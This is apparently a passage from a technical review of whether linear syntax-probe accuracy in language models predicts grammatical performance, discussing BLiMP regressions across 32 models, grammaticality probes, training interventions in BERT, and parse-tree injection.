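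A model can therefore use syntactic features to predict text but make little use of them when answering a question about that text. This is compatible with the finding that dropout probes could change the answers of a question-answering version of BERT, because that model had extra training for its task, while Gemma answered yes or no without any examples. However, the BERT result is not a reliable guide to how a general-purpose model answers questions.

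Kumon and Yanaka report a small sign of transfer in the other direction. They amplified the heads that handle filler-gap dependencies in an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, then tested the model on HANS. This is the inference dataset on which edits made with dropout probes had no effect in BERT.

| Multiplier | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51.6% |
| 1.0 (unedited) | 52.3% |
| 1.2 | 53.5% |
| 1.5 | 54.9% |

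Half of the HANS examples are entailments, so shifting every prediction towards one answer would raise accuracy only if the model already distinguished the examples to some extent. The steady rise suggests that the heads contribute something to inference. But each result comes from a single run, and even the best score is only five points above guessing.

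## Whether higher probe accuracy goes with better performance

The experiments so far changed something inside a single model and measured its output, so they don't show whether models perform better when probes can recover their syntax trees more accurately. If they do, researchers could use UUAS to compare models or guide training. The indirect evidence is mixed. Writing the correct parse into BERT improved its answers, and amplifying attention heads that track filler-gap dependencies improved Pythia's grammatical judgements. But the dropout probes with the largest effects on BERT were among the least accurate, and probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across the six properties in the amnesic probing study, although six properties are too few to support a firm conclusion.

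The largest comparison, which covers 32 models, finds no significant overall link between UUAS and grammatical accuracy. This rules out a strong link, but not a moderate one. Experiments that changed how models train suggest that a model may need syntactic structure to learn grammar, even though more structure does not make the model better.

### Loss, minimal pairs and downstream tasks

Performance can mean language-modelling loss, accuracy on minimal pairs, or accuracy on a downstream task such as answering questions. Researchers often convert loss to perplexity by raising $e$ to the power of the loss. Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would leave the model just as uncertain.

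Most of the minimal-pair results below come from *BLiMP* (2019), which contains 67 suites of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each suite isolates one contrast in English grammar, such as "These patients do respect themselves" versus "These patients do respect himself". Linguists wrote templates, a program filled them in, and crowd workers checked the labels. The templates keep the two sentences in a pair closely matched, but as *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out, they often produce implausible meanings and little variety in structure.

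A language model can predict text less well than another and still score higher on grammar. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) trained five types of model on four amounts of newspaper text, from 1 to 42 million words, and tested them on 34 sets of grammatical contrasts. One type, the recurrent neural network grammar, learns from parsed sentences. When both were trained on the largest dataset, it had a perplexity of 69.6, worse than the 57.1 of an ordinary recurrent network, but across all the datasets it scored clearly higher on the grammar tests.

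In *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021), more training data improved both perplexity and grammar scores, but models trained on the same data had almost the same perplexity and very different grammar scores. In *Composition, Attention, or Both?* (2022), some models that learned from parse trees had better perplexity than others but worse grammar scores. So probe accuracy could correlate with one measure of performance but not another. Pooling models trained on very different amounts of data can also produce a correlation between two measures that disappears among models trained on the same amount.

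### Thirty-two models and three syntax probes

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probe accuracy predicts accuracy on BLiMP. The researchers did not measure loss or downstream performance. They used 32 open models with between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. Of these, 21 were left-to-right models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama; seven were models that read in both directions, such as RoBERTa; and four were versions of T5, which has separate parts for reading and writing.

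They trained three syntax probes on the Penn Treebank:

- Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, with 256 output dimensions.
- An orthogonal version, which rotates the embedding and then stretches or shrinks each dimension.
- A head-word probe, which predicts each word's head directly. Its score, the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), counts a link only if its direction is right.

Before training, they subtracted each word's initial vector from its embedding to reduce the influence of word meaning. They picked the layer where the probe did best on the treebank and applied that probe to the acceptable sentence in every BLiMP pair. (To save computing time, they trained the orthogonal probe only at the structural probe's best layer.)

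A correlation alone would be hard to interpret, because a model with richer embeddings might do well on every probe and every test. So Agarwal and colleagues added a control probe unrelated to syntax trees. Given two words with the same part of speech, it predicts the distance between their GloVe vectors. GloVe is an older set of word vectors in which each word has the same vector in every sentence. If this probe predicts grammatical accuracy as well as the syntax probes do, there is little reason to attribute that accuracy to syntax.

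They then fitted a straight line, with each model as one data point:

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{probe score} + \text{error}$$

The table gives the slope $\beta_1$ for each probe. Adjusted $R^2$ is the share of the variation between models that the line explains, corrected for chance, which can make it negative. The last column converts it to a correlation, with a 95 per cent interval.

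| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.28 (−0.07 to 0.57) |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.26 (−0.10 to 0.56) |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | 0.00 (−0.35 to 0.35) |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 | 0.25 (−0.11 to 0.55) |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.64) |

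A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a UUAS ten points higher would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the slopes for the syntax probes is statistically significant. The only significant one in the table is for the control probe, and it is tiny.

Agarwal and colleagues also fitted a separate line for each of 13 areas of grammar and corrected the p-values for the number of tests. The link was significant only for anaphor agreement, the choice between words like "themselves" and "himself", with a p-value of 0.019 for the structural probe and 0.002 for the orthogonal one. The head-word probe showed no significant link there. None of the probes showed a significant link for subject-verb agreement or filler-gap dependencies, where a parse should help most.

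They suspect that the anaphor result is spurious, because the control probe also predicted scores in one area, irregular verb forms (p = 0.009). This shows that a probe unrelated to syntax can predict a grammar score. But the control did not predict anaphor agreement, and adding it to the regression barely changed the structural probe's slope there, from 0.165 to 0.168. The anaphor result could be real but not extend to other areas.

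### What the null result rules out

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that recovering syntax with linear probes does not "at all" predict performance on targeted tests. This is stronger than 32 models can support. For the structural probe, the adjusted $R^2$ of 0.049 gives

$$R^2 = 1-(1-0.049)\times\frac{30}{31} = 0.080, \qquad r = \sqrt{0.080} = 0.28$$

and the standard method for the uncertainty of a correlation gives the interval

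$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.282) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{32-3}}\right) = (-0.07,\ 0.57)$$

The study rules out a correlation of 0.8 but not one of 0.5. At the upper limit of 0.57, UUAS would account for about a third of the variation in BLiMP scores. If the true correlation is about 0.48, a study of 32 models has an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance. If it is 0.3, the chance is under 40 per cent, and raising it to 80 per cent would take about 85 models. The upper limit for the head-word probe is lower, at 0.35, so any link may depend on how the probe extracts the tree.

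These calculations treat the models as independent, but the models come from only 13 families. Four sizes of GPT-2 trained on the same text provide less evidence than four unrelated models would, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than calculated.

Some single areas of grammar showed sizeable correlations that were not significant after correction for multiple tests. For the structural probe, the correlation was about 0.45 for binding (which noun a pronoun can refer to) and 0.44 for negative polarity items. Either would have been significant if it had been the only test. But ellipsis had a correlation of about −0.46, and across all 13 areas seven slopes were positive and six negative. We would expect fewer negative slopes if more readable syntax generally helped with grammar, so this mix is better evidence against a general link than the overall p-value is.

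#### Similar scores and mixed types of model

A narrow spread of scores makes any correlation harder to find. Chen and Chin report a UUAS between 0.56 and 0.67 for all 13 of their left-to-right models, even though the largest has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest. At Agarwal and colleagues' slope, that whole range corresponds to 1.5 points on BLiMP. Suppose the true correlation across a very varied set of models is 0.6, and a study happens to pick models with half the usual spread in UUAS. The expected correlation falls to

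$$\frac{0.6\times 0.5}{\sqrt{1-0.6^2+(0.6\times 0.5)^2}} = 0.35$$

The models' BLiMP scores may also have been too similar for the head-word probe to have any predictive power, which is an explanation Agarwal and colleagues give.

The regressions also pool different types of model. A bidirectional model may have a higher UUAS because it uses the whole sentence. Its BLiMP score comes from hiding one word at a time and adding up the log-probabilities, whereas a left-to-right model predicts each word in turn. If one type tends to have higher UUAS and the other higher BLiMP scores, a positive link within each type could vanish in the pooled data. Three of the models are ELECTRA discriminators, which are trained to detect words that another network has replaced rather than to predict words, so their sentence scores may not measure the same thing as the others'. Fitting the 21 left-to-right models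 separately would address both concerns but would reduce statistical power even further.

### Matching the right edge to the right answer

Averages over a whole benchmark could miss a link between one edge of the tree and one grammatical choice. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the verb has to agree with "prints", so the edge that matters joins "prints" to "aggravate". Agarwal and colleagues call this the critical edge. They checked whether the structural probe recovered it in sentences where the model preferred the correct verb form, such as "aggravate" over "aggravates".

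The comparison of probe and model outcomes covered four of the hardest suites, two on subject-verb agreement and two on filler-gap dependencies, with between 236 and 972 usable pairs in each. In three of the four, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models. A match means that the probe found the edge and the model chose correctly, or that both failed.

The match rate, which counts how often the probe and the model both succeed or both fail, is a poor measure of association. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 pairs right, and the probe finds the critical edge in 500 sentences, all of them among those 900. Finding the edge then guarantees the right choice, but the outcomes match in only 600 sentences, the 500 where both succeed and the 100 where both fail. With no relationship, they would match in about 500. A match rate of 60 per cent may sound like chance,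 but it is compatible with anything from a weak relationship to a guarantee, depending on how often each side succeeds. Comparing the model's accuracy when the probe finds the edge with its accuracy when the probe doesn't would be more informative.

Agarwal and colleagues tested, for each model and suite, whether whole-sentence UUAS was higher on the pairs the model got right than on those it got wrong. UUAS was higher for at least one model in 26 of the 67 suites, and for at least five models in only eight. But one wrong edge out of six barely changes a sentence's UUAS, even when that edge determines the verb. And when a model gets nearly every pair right, there are few failures to compare.

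Probe accuracy could also match performance poorly even if a model uses its parse. The attachment errors in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* were most common when the two nouns matched in number. Both nouns then require the same verb form, so a model with the wrong tree would still choose the correct one.

### Probes that read grammaticality instead of trees

Another kind of probe does separate models clearly. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tried to tell whether a sentence is grammatical directly from the embedding of its final punctuation mark. Their probe was the direction between the average embedding of grammatical sentences and the average embedding of ungrammatical ones. They trained it on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook and tested it on BLiMP, using 25 left-to-right models with 14 million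 to 14 billion parameters.

A probe succeeded on a suite if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points and the difference was significant. Probes succeeded on 13 per cent of the suites for the smallest Pythia model and 94 per cent for the largest Qwen3 model. Li and Kim also trained probes on one BLiMP suite and tested them on others. In that experiment, model size explained 59 per cent of the variation in success, a correlation of about 0.77, which is easy to detect with 25 models. If UUAS predicted grammatical accuracy that well, Agarwal and colleagues would almost certainly have detected the relationship.

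Li and Kim also compared the probe with the model's own probabilities by checking which sentence in each pair got the higher score. The probe did up to 13 points worse than the probabilities in small models and up to 7 points better in some larger ones. On some suites, nearly every model's embeddings separated good sentences from bad ones better than its probabilities did, and on others the reverse was true. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that its probe scores did not simply reproduce probability.

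Li and Kim tested the explanation that the probes detect how likely a sentence is rather than whether it is grammatical. They trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which should have reversed the judgments of a probe that relied on probability. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. So a model can encode that a sentence is ungrammatical and still give it a higher probability than its grammatical partner, perhaps because the ungrammatical sentence uses more common words. A better tree probe would not close this gap between encoding and performance within a single model.

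### Changing syntax during training

Comparing finished models doesn't show what would happen if one of them had less syntactic structure. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested this by training versions of BERT-base from scratch and measuring all three kinds of performance. They studied syntax in the models' attention instead of their embeddings. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in linking words that are connected in the parse tree, such as a verb and its object. They call this syntactic attention structure, and measured it by picking the best head for each grammatical relation and counting how often its strongest attention link was to the right word.

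In ordinary training, this structure appeared abruptly, during a steep drop in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. BLiMP accuracy began its own sharp rise shortly afterwards. The order suggests that the structure helps the model learn grammar, but both could be consequences of something else, so Chen and colleagues added a term to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

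$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's usual loss, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that attach to $x_i$ in the tree, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention in any head between $x_i$ and one of those words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between syntactically linked words, and a negative one rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three training runs. GLUE is a set of downstream language tasks, for which each model was trained further.

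| Training | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention suppressed | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Syntactic attention promoted | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing syntactic structure in BERT's attention made the model worse on every measure. Promoting it did not improve the model's grammar, and it raised loss and lowered downstream accuracy even more than suppression did.

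Besides removing syntax, the penalty may make it harder for BERT to use relevant context, because words linked in the tree are often the most useful for predicting each other. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause might be something closely associated with the attention structure. Penalising attention between unlinked words that are equally close together would help to separate the effect of losing syntax from the effect of losing context.

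The study also compared 25 released copies of BERT-base that differ only in their random seeds. Across these copies, parse accuracy did not correlate with loss or with BLiMP. The reported $R^2$ values, −2821 and −317, cannot come from a fitted regression line, which never does worse on its own data than predicting the average. They therefore don't measure the size of the correlation, and the conclusion rests on the scatter plots. With 25 models, a true correlation would also have to be about 0.54 for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Removing syntactic structure from BERT does hurt its grammar, but ordinary differences in how much structure the copies encode have no visible effect.

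#### Giving a model the right tree

In *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, Gao, Wang and Ding (2026) added a module to two left-to-right models that lets them use parse trees from a separate parser. They then trained the models further on multiple-choice questions. The fair comparison is with models given the same extra training without parse trees.

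| Model and test | Original | Extra training, no trees | Extra training with trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BLiMP | 78.58 | 80.87 | 83.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU (exam questions) | 69.98 | 70.12 | 71.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 61.79 | 62.74 | 63.23 |
| Llama 3 8B, BLiMP | 79.95 | 80.70 | 84.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 54.14 | 53.78 | 54.97 |
| Llama 3 8B, HellaSwag | 61.76 | 63.24 | 64.85 |

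The trees added 2 to 4 points on BLiMP and 0.5 to 1.6 on the downstream tasks shown. These gains depended on using the right trees. With random ones, Qwen's BLiMP score fell to 74.36, below where it started.

UUAS rose too, so here higher probe accuracy did go with better grammatical performance. But a parser supplied the model's trees, and the probe may partly have been recovering those. The parser may also have given the ungrammatical sentences odd trees, which could help the model reject them. UUAS rose mainly in the lower and upper layers, but it usually peaks in the middle layers, so a study that scored each model only at its best layer, as Agarwal and colleagues did, might have found little change.

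### Following a model through training

If readable syntax drives performance, probe accuracy should rise as a model improves, but probes for simpler properties show that it doesn't always. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) followed OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B through training and found that a word's dictionary form became harder to read with a linear probe as the models trained and improved. The word's inflection, such as whether it is plural, stayed easy to read.

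Probe accuracy can also level off while the model is still changing. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) applies linear probes, including one for simple grammatical violations, to 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and 20 of OLMo 3 7B. It also measures how well each probe withstands noise added to the embeddings, to distinguish checkpoints after accuracy has levelled off.

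Grammatical accuracy does not rise uniformly either. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained Meta's OPT model on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP, without probes, at intervals over 30,800 steps. In 34 of the 67 suites, the model favoured the grammatical sentences both early and late in training, and in nine it came to favour them only later. In the other 24, it favoured the ungrammatical sentences early on and never switched.

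Some of these failures may be due more to BLiMP's sentences than to the model's grammar. Manna and colleagues trace several to common word pairs. In one suite, the bad sentences tend to begin with frequent sequences like "What is", and the good ones with "What" followed by a noun. In others, the good and bad sentences use different verbs. A model could have a perfect tree for both sentences and still prefer the one with more common words. Such failures weaken any correlation between BLiMP and a syntax probe, no matter how much the model relies on its trees.

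### How models can use syntax without UUAS ranking them

Intervention studies found that changing a model's representation of syntax changes its predictions, yet UUAS hardly predicts which models are better at grammar. These results are compatible because UUAS measures how much of the syntax tree a linear map can recover, while grammatical accuracy depends on how much of the tree the model represents in any form and how often the model uses it.

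Suppose three hypothetical models each choose between a singular and a plural verb. When a model follows its parse, it chooses correctly if the parse links the verb to the right subject. When it doesn't follow its parse, it guesses and is right half the time.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links represented correctly | 96% | 96% | 90% |
| Share of those links that a linear probe can read | 80% | 90% | 90% |
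| Choices that follow the parse | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| **UUAS** | 77% | 86% | 81% |
| **Verb accuracy** | 91% | 78% | 86% |

Model B has the highest UUAS and the lowest task accuracy, and the reverse is true of Model A. All three models still use syntax. Editing the parse so that the other verb becomes correct would change a model's choice in 60 to 90 per cent of sentences. The numbers are invented, but some evidence supports each difference between the models.

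In BERT, a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much edits made with it changed the output. Models may also encode more syntax than a test requires. When Chen and colleagues promoted syntactic attention, BLiMP accuracy began to climb before the attention structure had finished developing. They suggest the structure only has to reach a threshold. If every fully trained model has passed it, the remaining differences in parse accuracy won't affect the score, but removing the structure still will.

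Models can also build the same tree differently. *Derivational Probing* (2025) measured at which layer each part of the tree appears in BERT. If $S(\ell)$ is the UUAS for that part using layers up to $\ell$, and $L$ is the last layer, its expected layer is

$$E[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \times \frac{S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)}{S(L)-S(0)}$$

If half of the gain comes at layer 3 and half at layer 7, the expected layer is 5. The study tested agreement in sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base got 984 of 1,000 right and BERT-large 983, and their UUAS followed similar curves. But in the sentences that BERT-base got wrong, the links between the main verb and its dependents tended to form too early, before the subject phrase was complete, while in BERT-large's failures they tended to form too late.

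With only 16 and 17 failures and no intervention, the evidence suggests this cause but does not demonstrate it. If the explanation is right, a sentence's tree can be correct by the final layer but not at the layers where the model chooses the verb. The sentence would still get a perfect UUAS at the best layer.
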